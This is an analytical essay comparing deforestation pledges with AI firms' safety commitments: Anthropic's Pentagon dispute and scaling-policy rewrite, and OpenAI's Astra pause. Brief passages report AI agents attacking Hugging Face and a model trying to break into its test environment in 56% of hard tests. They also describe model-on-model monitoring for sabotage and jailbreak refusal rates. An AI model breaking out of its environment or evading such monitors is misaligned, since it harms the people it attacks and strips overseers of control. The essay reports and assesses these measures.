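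On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

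The soy traders gave up their pledge under similar pressure, but Anthropic kept its limits. Anthropic may have been better able to afford the lost revenue. It told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if they took full effect, but it earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone.

Anthropic's refusal may not have changed much about how the military uses AI. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a rapid move to other companies' models. If those companies accept the uses Anthropic refused, the refusal will have led to leakage.

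### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company had to fight in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any comparable model. Anthropic could not access Claude once it was running on a Pentagon system, so it could not have shut the model off during an operation. The day after the designation became final, the official who wrote the risk assessment had emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

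Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers but objected to the much wider punishment. A senior Pentagon official nevertheless reaffirmed the blacklist on 3 September, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026).

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the second designation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could overrule Hegseth's judgment. On 25 September those two judges upheld the designation and rejected the claim of retaliation, while Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply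 sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

The rulings conflict on whether the government retaliated, but they concern different laws and measures. The appeals court dealt with the Pentagon's power to keep Claude out of its own and its contractors' systems. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that Claude's "continued integration" into those systems was a security risk covered by the law. Lin's ruling also struck down the government-wide ban and the order against doing any business with Anthropic.

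On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it. The full court has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. Until it reverses this panel's decision, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

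Other companies now know that they can lose more than one contract by keeping a promise. They also know that a court may block the widest penalties, though Anthropic needed six months to win that ruling and a higher court could still overturn it.

### The case for exemptions

Governments must defend the country and make sure people have enough to eat, and they cannot set aside these duties because of a pledge. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses". Elected governments, unlike Anthropic's board, answer to voters for decisions about war.

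The worry about reliability also has some basis. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic fixed the problem promptly, but an army in the middle of an operation might not have time to wait for a fix. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy a different model, but a poor reason to stop a company that makes aircraft parts from using Claude in its accounts department.

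An explicit exception can also be better than a broken promise. If Norway had insisted on a moratorium with no exceptions, Indonesia might have refused to sign, or signed and planted rice in the forest anyway. With the exceptions in writing, Norway knew roughly what it was paying for. Likewise, a government that will use AI in its army tells the public more by excluding defence from an AI law than by including it and ignoring the rules.

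This defence is convincing only if the exempted project serves the purpose that justified it. In the 1990s Indonesia drained about a million hectares of peatland in Borneo to grow rice and harvested very little. Much of the dried peat later burned. Two-thirds of the land planned for the Merauke project is for sugar cane to make fuel rather than food.

The exception also needs limits. Indonesia could have capped the area of primary forest it would give up for food and published each licence it granted under the exception. The Pentagon could have asked Anthropic to allow specific additional uses instead of all lawful uses.

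Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was clear because it named the two uses it ruled out. But according to Lin's order, Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its limits. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both bans, Anthropic would have had to take the Pentagon's word that it was obeying them.

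## What happens when a pledge's deadline passes?

A government that exempts a favoured project can argue that it is still keeping its promise. That is harder once a deadline has passed, because anyone can ask whether the signatory did what it said. Signatories missed most of the forest-pledge deadlines that fell in 2020 and 2025, and another round falls in 2030. AI companies have had fewer deadlines and mostly easier ones, since publishing a document takes less work than changing how thousands of farmers use their land.

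### The Consumer Goods Forum in 2020

The Consumer Goods Forum's board pledged in 2010 to help achieve zero net deforestation by 2020. More than a year before the deadline, it was clear that members would miss it. Greenpeace found that none of the consumer goods companies it contacted could show that its supplies were deforestation-free, according to *Consumer Goods Forum will not achieve deforestation goal* (2019) by Global Canopy, a non-profit that tracks companies' forest policies. Some didn't know where their goods came from, and others still had suppliers linked to forest clearing. Cargill had said publicly that summer that the target was unlikely to be met, according to Just Food's *FMCG giants try again on deforestation*.

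The forum admitted this in September 2020. Its social sustainability director, Didier Bergeret, said that members had made progress but that their approach, which relied heavily on certifying individual supply chains, "was not agile enough". FoodNavigator's *Food giants launch new deforestation pledge after missing 2020 objectives* (2020) describes the replacement, a Forest Positive Coalition whose members agreed to follow a roadmap for each commodity and report on a set of indicators. Seventeen companies joined the coalition, whereas the forum had made its 2010 pledge on behalf of 400.

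Nestlé moved its deadline for verifying all its key raw materials as deforestation-free to the end of 2022. By March 2020, it had verified 85% of them, and it expected to pass 90% by the end of that year. For 2025, it reported that at least 80% of its beef, coffee, palm oil, paper and soy, but only 46% of its cocoa, was free of deforestation and of damage to other natural land. These figures cover more goods and use a stricter standard than the 2020 figure, so they don't show that Nestlé did worse, and it remains one of the better performers.

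### From "no later than 2020" to "well before 2030"

The New York Declaration on Forests had a similar deadline. Its second goal was to "support and help meet" the private sector's aim of eliminating deforestation from farm goods "by no later than 2020" (quoted in Climate Focus, *Progress on the New York Declaration on Forests*, 2015). By 2019 the declaration's signatories included 49 companies and 10 financial institutions (Global Canopy, 2019).

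Forest Trends' *Natural Forests Still In Decline Despite Global Coordination Behind New York Declaration* reports that the world lost 42% more tree cover a year in 2014–2017 than in 2001–2013. That figure includes fires and logging, so it is only a rough guide to what the companies' suppliers were doing. Members had pledged to restore 170 million hectares but had restored 26.7 million by 2019, about 16%, according to Earthsight's *New York Declaration to halve global forest loss ‘impossible’ to achieve*. Reporting on the official 2020 progress assessment, the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, judged that by some measures the world was further from stopping deforestation than when the declaration was signed (WRI, 2020).

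The goal's wording then changed. Forest Declaration Assessment's *Eliminate deforestation from agricultural commodities* (2022) uses the phrase "reach the private sector goal" of eliminating deforestation "well before 2030". "Reach" is stronger than the earlier "support and help meet", but the deadline is much weaker. Although 2026 is surely well before 2030 and 2029 surely isn't, nobody can name the day on which signatories will have missed the goal.

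### The 2025 targets

Many leading companies set a 2025 target for ending deforestation in their supply chains. Global Canopy's *Data shows regulation drives action* (2026) concludes that these high-profile targets "have now been missed". It assesses the 500 companies with the most influence over deforestation. Only 19 had strong commitments for all their goods and were carrying those commitments out significantly better than most, while 168 had no commitment for any.

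The Accountability Framework initiative's *AFi-CDP Brief* (2026), published in July, covers the larger group of 1,583 companies that reported to CDP in 2025:

| What the companies reported | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How much of their supply was deforestation-free | 647 | 41% |
| The same, comprehensively and to a high standard | 275 | 17% |
| High-quality figures, and at least one supply chain more than 90% deforestation-free | 169 | 11% |
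| All disclosed supply chains at least 90% deforestation-free | 120 | 8% |

Not all these companies had a 2025 target, and they filed their reports before the year was over. AFi expects the 2026 reports to show which companies met their targets. Even so, 92% of the companies were still far from eliminating deforestation or couldn't show otherwise. Among the 275 with good data, 61% had at least one supply chain that was nearly deforestation-free. Good records probably help a company find and drop suppliers linked to deforestation, but companies with poor results also have less reason to publish them.

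Palm oil came closest to the target. Several leading companies now buy palm oil that is more than 90% deforestation-free, according to Trellis' *Unilever, Danone and Nestlé come close to eliminating deforestation* (2025). A company at 95% has missed a target of 100%, but it is much closer than one that never started. It's unclear how much of this progress the pledges caused, since clearing on Indonesian plantations fell about as fast without them.

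### Silence, delay, a smaller promise or a report

In its sustainability report of 8 July 2026, JBS substantially rolled back its zero-deforestation target and limited its climate target to emissions from its own factories, vehicles and electricity. The climate target now leaves out cattle and deforestation, which produce most of the company's emissions. JBS made these changes quietly, according to Mongabay's *Meat giant JBS silently ditches bolder environmental targets in latest review* (2026). Nike removed paper and pulp from its public sustainability reporting a year after making a commitment on them. Global Canopy lists Nike among 14 companies that reduced their ambition in 2025, along with Minerva, which had signed the 2009 cattle agreement.

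Before leaving the Soy Moratorium, Cargill changed what it counted as deforestation by replacing the pact's 2008 cut-off date with 2020, the year used in the European Union's deforestation rules. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cargill weakens Amazon no-deforestation vow, raising concerns about wider backslide* reports that this let the company describe 99.3% of its soy as deforestation-free. With the old date, the figure would have been 94%.

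Other groups report on their activities. In January 2026 the Forest Positive Coalition, by then 22 companies, announced that 75% of its members disclosed progress on its recommended indicators, 56% had fully adopted its method for measuring palm oil and 36% had adopted the one for beef (Consumer Goods Forum, *Forest Positive Coalition publishes 2025 report on deforestation- and conversion-free supply chain*, 2026). A member could do all three and still buy from cleared land. The soy traders' own group, whose members handle most of Brazil's soy exports, reports only 262 farms enrolled in its programme and just over 150 hectares of degraded land under restoration (WBCSD, *Soft Commodities Forum 2025 Annual Report*).

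Reporting is still the most useful of these responses. Outsiders can say that Nestlé is at 46% for cocoa because Nestlé publishes the figure. They can say very little about a company that stops reporting, which is presumably why some companies stop.

### Is the 2030 goal still possible?

Governments set a goal in New York, and repeated it in Glasgow, of halting forest loss by 2030, which is four years away. *Global forest damage continues despite decline in deforestation* (Muser Press, 2026) reports that this October's Forest Declaration Assessment found that deforestation fell by 15% in 2025, to just over 7 million hectares. The average since 2021 had been more than 8 million hectares a year (Shah, 2026, *World Lost More Than 7 Million Hectares of Forest in 2025*).

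Deforestation is falling too slowly to reach zero by 2030. It averaged 8.27 million hectares a year in 2018–2020, according to the Forest Declaration Assessment's *Summary for policymakers* (2025). A straight line from there to zero in 2030 would allow about 5 million hectares in 2024 and 4.1 million in 2025. The world cleared 8.07 million hectares in 2024, 63% over that limit, and was roughly 70% over in 2025. In relative terms, it fell further behind even though 2025 was its best year. WRI's *Tropical Rainforest Loss Drops 36% in 2025, but Fires Threaten Global Progress* (2026) also puts the excess at about 70%. If deforestation fell by as many hectares in each of the next five years as it did in 2025, the world would still clear nearly a million hectares in 2030.

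The improvement seems to be due more to governments than to pledges. Much of it came from Brazil, where President Lula's government tightened enforcement and increased penalties. Clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell to about 3,300 km² in the year to July 2026, the lowest since records began in 1988 (Ritchie, 2026, *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon falls to its lowest year on record*). That year includes the seven months after the main soy traders left the moratorium. WRI warns that part of the fall in tropical forest loss was a lull after the extreme fires of 2024. In 2025, tropical Africa cleared almost as much forest as tropical Latin America and the Caribbean.

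The 2030 deadline has not yet passed, but governments are already adding plans for meeting the goal. Brazil has drawn up a roadmap that calls for yearly investment in forests to triple to $300 billion (Nitnaware, 2026, *COP30 forest roadmap calls for faster action as deforestation persists*). Some countries declined to sign on, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

### Who had a framework by the Paris summit?

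The Seoul commitments set the clearest deadline for AI companies. The 16 organisations that signed in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

| Signatory | Framework by the summit? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, since September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Yes, since December 2023 |
| Google | Yes, published days before the Seoul summit |
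| Naver | Yes, June 2024 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft | Yes, February 2025 |
| xAI | A draft |
| IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | No, and still not on METR's list in December 2025 |

Nine of the 16 original signatories met the deadline, or ten if xAI's draft counts. METR's total of twelve includes xAI and two companies that signed later, the chipmaker Nvidia and the start-up Magic. Some of the remaining six, including IBM, had published general material on responsible AI, but METR didn't count it as a frontier safety framework. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed, so it had little work left for a framework to cover.

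This is a much better record than the forest companies have, and the deadline probably helped. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed, so the pledge did not produce those. But five of the other six frameworks came out within days of the deadline, although the companies could have published them at any time in the nearly nine months before it. Those companies may have written something eventually without a deadline, but it is hard to believe that they all happened to finish in the same fortnight.

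A company could meet the deadline with a weak framework. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published an eight-page document that applied only to unspecified future models and gave few details of how xAI would address the risks. The company promised a revised version within three months, which made 10 May 2025 the new deadline. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that xAI missed it without comment. xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, in July and published the finished framework on 20 August, 102 days late.

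### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Computing power is an AI company's scarcest resource, so this looked like one of the most expensive safety promises any of them had made.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that it had never received anything close to the 20% of computing power it was promised and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

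OpenAI technically hasn't missed the deadline, because the four years end in July 2027. It could still argue that alignment work across the company will have used the promised amount by then. The promise is easier to meet than it sounds, since the 20% refers only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company now has 20 times as much, the promise amounts to 1% of its present computing power. OpenAI has never published the figures that would let outsiders check. If it had set a yearly target and published its progress each year, the public would have learned of the team's shortage within twelve months, rather than through former employees who spoke to a magazine.

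### Safety reports that arrive after the model

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a model card or system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, its safety tests and their results. The White House signatories promised such reports for significant new models, but not by the day of release.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card about three weeks later, by which time anyone could use the model. It had called the release experimental and said that documentation would come when the model became generally available. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

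The parliamentarians had a case, because a safety report is most useful before millions of people start using a model, but so did Google, because nothing it had signed set a date for the report. The label "experimental" changed which releases Google's promise applied to, much as a new cut-off year changed the scope of Cargill's.

OpenAI has also released models without publishing their system cards at the same time. It released its Deep Research tool at the beginning of February 2025 and the system card more than three weeks later. That April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said the model didn't need one because it was not at the frontier. xAI took six weeks to publish a report on Grok 4. These delays are short compared with Nestlé's, but a model can be out of date within months, so a few weeks may be much of the time in which the report matters.

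### Anthropic's list of dated goals

Anthropic has tried a different design. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which its revised scaling policy introduced in February 2026, is a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic (2026) presents the goals as subject to change, so nothing binds the company to them, but it records each change in a log with the date and a reason. The log had twelve entries by 19 October. The company says it will try to avoid making a goal less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". It keeps the old versions of finished or altered goals in an archive, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), which held five goals by then:

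| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Logged as done on 2 April; later stages finished on 30 September, after one date moved from 15 May |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks | 1 July 2026 | Logged as done on 8 July |
| Check training and models against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly unfinished |
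| Build a system that finds ways round its safeguards better than outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

By its own count, Anthropic completed four of the five, retired one and missed none. A stricter judge would pass only the data report and the testing system without reservations. Anthropic logged the policy proposals a week after their target date, though it may have finished them earlier. It postponed part of the security work by four and a half months to work on more urgent improvements, and announced the delay ten days before the original date. When it declared that part "broadly achieved", it had built prototypes of a more secure working environment but had not focused on the physical security controls that were also in the plan.

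The retired goal comes closest to a miss. Anthropic had promised to test its arguments about its models' alignment thoroughly, and admits it tested them less extensively than intended. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, because the check found nothing that other reviews hadn't already caught. That is a sensible reason to stop, but Anthropic announced the decision 18 days after the target date and has not yet set a new alignment goal.

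The design worked best for the testing goal. In February Anthropic defined success as finding more substantial weaknesses than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its automated system then matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, usually within two days, while the outsiders had weeks or months. Anthropic ran and judged the comparison itself, but at least it had described the test eight months earlier.

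Anthropic's score of four out of five still makes its record look better than it is, because some of the goals were easy. The company was "highly confident" from the start that it would write the data report and choose the security projects, neither of which depended on anyone else. No forest company could meet its pledge by writing a report. Any company can improve its record on deadlines by setting itself small tasks.

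### Can anyone miss a vague promise?

The Consumer Goods Forum could have claimed in 2020 that it had kept its pledge, since it had promised only to "mobilise resources". Instead it conceded that its efforts had fallen short, apparently because people remembered "zero" and "2020" but not the exact promise. The deadline gave journalists and campaigners a reason to ask about the pledge, and the forum a reason to find out what had gone wrong.

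A pledge without a deadline may never reach a point at which it has clearly failed. The White House signatories promised research into the risks AI poses to society, but set no date by which they must have done enough. Assessors also tend to judge vague targets leniently. A UN report in May 2026 counted seven of 26 global forest targets as broadly achieved, 17 as partially achieved and only two as off track, according to Down To Earth's *Two key targets reversing forest loss and eliminating extreme poverty*. One of the two off-track targets was reversing forest loss.

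Being vague about dates has some merit. Researchers often can't know when they will solve a problem, and a company that is sure to be embarrassed by a missed date may rush the work or refuse to set a date at all. xAI met the Paris deadline with a draft that was hardly worth publishing. Anthropic's log handles this problem fairly well because the company can move a date if it explains why.

A date alone doesn't let outsiders judge whether a pledge has been kept, though. By 15 January 2027 Anthropic aims either to publish proposals for governments on controlling the pace of AI development or to explain why it decided not to, so it can miss that goal only by saying nothing. By July 2027 it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements, but it has removed sensitive details from the public version of the Roadmap. All its full-time employees can read the full version and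 could object if the company exaggerated, but outsiders would have to take its word. The goal due on 15 December 2026, a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators inside AI companies, is much easier to judge because anyone can check whether Anthropic has published it by then.

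## What happened when AI companies' promises to pause came due?

A promise to pause comes due when a model reaches a capability threshold before the company has the required safeguards, rather than on a set date. Of AI companies' promises, this is the most similar to the soy traders' refusal to buy beans from newly cleared land.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before any model had met the conditions for a pause. In August, OpenAI found that its next model might have reached the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity, slowed its work and released the model just under four weeks later. In late November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, although its policy no longer required it to.

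### The promise Anthropic made in 2023

Anthropic organised the early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels, which are sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Level 3 safeguards are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left level 4 and above largely undefined because the models that would need them were still several generations away. It said it would pause if a model needed the next level of safeguards before they were ready. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

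Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, and Williams and Freund, writing for the research institute GovAI, trace how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a "clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, didn't require an emergency. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, though it would then also press the US government to regulate.

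Anthropic relaxed smaller rules too. In 2024 it finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month limit, then extended the limit to six months because the short interval had led to rushed testing. In May 2025 it decided that its level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model's weights. It argued that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get round a model's filters than to steal the model. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the same month it first had to put it into practice.

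### What version 3.0 removed and added

The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped Anthropic's commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic kept its existing level 3 protections, so no existing safeguard became weaker. But it moved the harder future requirements into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. One recommendation is security strong enough to stop most states from stealing a model's weights, roughly the standard that the research organisation RAND calls SL4.

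Anthropic also gave up a promise to write an "affirmative case" once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. In it, the company would explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

In return, Anthropic introduced periodic risk reports and a roadmap of dated goals. It also requires both its board and its independent trust to approve the risk report if it judges the danger from the whole industry to be high and goes ahead largely because rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway.

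The company still promises to delay a model in two situations, which version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out in an appendix on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead, and no rival will soon have a comparable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead |
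| All rivals with comparable models can make such an argument | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first two rows apply only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. Neither would apply to a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

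As Williams and Freund point out, this reverses the old competitor clause. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs. If two developers both adopt the old kind of clause, both start with strong safeguards and neither may relax them until the other does. If both adopt the new kind, each can wait for the other to go first, and both can comply for years without strengthening their safeguards.

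### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the new version. One was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and stronger models are available before such studies finish. The company adopted stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it could not use such uncertain evidence to persuade others to act.

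Another threshold, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, was becoming just as hard to judge. On 10 February, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that this was "increasingly difficult" to rule out with confidence.

The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that governments would respond as models crossed the thresholds, but US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the later requirements. Level 3 had proved manageable, but RAND considers its highest security standard, SL5, "currently not possible" and expects that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

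The ambiguity is a good reason to improve the thresholds but a weak reason to drop the pause. Anthropic could have kept treating unclear results as crossings, as it did with biology. The third reason is more serious, since nobody gains from a promise the company can't keep. However, the standard Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations was SL4, one level below the one RAND considers impossible.

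The collective-action problem underlies all three reasons. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful ones lose their influence. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, though, Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before having to pause, because it expected the disadvantage to become too great.

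### Did Anthropic break a promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking promises "that many people relied upon" when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself irrevocably.

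Karnofsky is right that the exception was in the text, where anyone who read the footnotes could find it. The Soy Moratorium's members were also free to leave at any time. But Anthropic had benefited from looking more firmly committed than it was, and Williams and Freund note that it did not correct the impression. Someone who trusted the company because of its promise to pause has good reason to feel misled, even if the footnotes allowed the change.

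Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably. They think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a clear promise to pause attracts public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas a risk report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead is much less likely to draw attention.

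But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also accept its argument that the old policy gave it a reason to deceive itself. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold means an expensive delay, the staff who run the tests have a motive to find that it has not. They would rather Anthropic openly drop an unrealistic promise than keep it or use the exception to get out of it.

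Their main criticism was that Anthropic could have promised more in its place, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

### Four companies weaken their pledges

Some of that weakening had already happened. In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

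These conditions make the clause safer than the exception Anthropic had at the time. Two companies that must each stay more protective than the other cannot lower each other's safeguards very far, and the public would at least know that OpenAI had used the clause. However, OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies and sorted it under 37 indicators, from outside testing to protection for whistleblowers. Five of the companies also completed its survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas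 they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+.

The grades depend heavily on what companies publish and how each expert weighs it, and the institute could not verify the companies' claims. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which measures opinion more than conduct. The finding about pauses is easier to check because it concerns published policies. But "weakened or voided" covers cases as different as Anthropic, which withdrew its general promise, and OpenAI, which still had a rule about halting development at its highest threshold.

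The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had come to support a pause in principle, but only if several companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None offered to go first. Two months after the index's evidence cutoff, OpenAI slowed down without waiting for anyone else.

### OpenAI's pause

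Under OpenAI's framework, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from start to finish. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level.

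It had already been slowing down since its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The main events were:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July, right after the incident | Stopped its research clusters from running frontier models that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet |
| By about 4 August | Began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results, on its newest models intended for release |
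| 7 August | Announced the finding on Astra and paused internal work with it that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Announced the two-week pause, with its largest planned training run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level |
| 3 September | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI did not say when the two-week pause began, but the pause was over by 18 August, so it must have begun by about 4 August.

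The company never completely stopped work on Astra. It kept up its research and customer products, and some Astra training continued because it already met the new rules. The training run it paused longest was for future versions of Astra, so that pause did not delay the model released in September. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused only parts of the work and always intended to release the model.

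Still, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from moving the company's work into more secure environments. The company also expanded a system in which AI models monitor other models for signs of hacking, theft or sabotage. If the system raises a top-priority alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

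This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, so a job that takes 1,000 hours of chip time needs about 200 more. That is a lot for a company short of chips, although the 20% applies only to running those models, not to all of OpenAI's computing power. The monitoring is also likely to be a bigger burden in the long run than the pause was, because it continues after the pause has ended.

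### The framework, the incident or outside pressure?

The two-week pause began before OpenAI reached its finding on Astra, so the finding cannot have caused the pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes pausing training after the July incident to make the company's systems more secure. On 18 August, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the incident specifically (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). But its post that day gives both the incident and Astra as reasons for acting.

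The framework most clearly influenced what OpenAI did from 7 August. OpenAI halted Astra work that did not meet the new security rules, and it extended monitoring from training and testing to every internal use of Astra with tools. It also made the finding public. Without a written threshold, OpenAI might have strengthened its security without telling anyone how capable Astra was. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

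Outside pressure is harder to assess. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees, had just come out, and OpenAI borrowed its word when it described its own "pacing". *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. OpenAI also knew that the government could stop a release. The Future of Life Institute says that in June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model, Fable 5, within days of its launch, and that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. But there is no sign that anyone ordered the August pause, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

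The incident therefore probably started the slowdown, while the framework led OpenAI to extend it to Astra and make it public. Pressure from employees and politicians may have made both steps easier to justify inside the company. If so, the framework contributed, but less than "OpenAI paused as promised" suggests. It is also hard to know whether OpenAI would have enforced the threshold so readily if it hadn't just had a serious accident.

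### Was four weeks long enough?

Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI first announced that the model might be Critical. The short pause isn't in itself evidence of bad faith, because OpenAI had promised to wait for adequate safeguards and might have built them quickly. Its tests give some support for this. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

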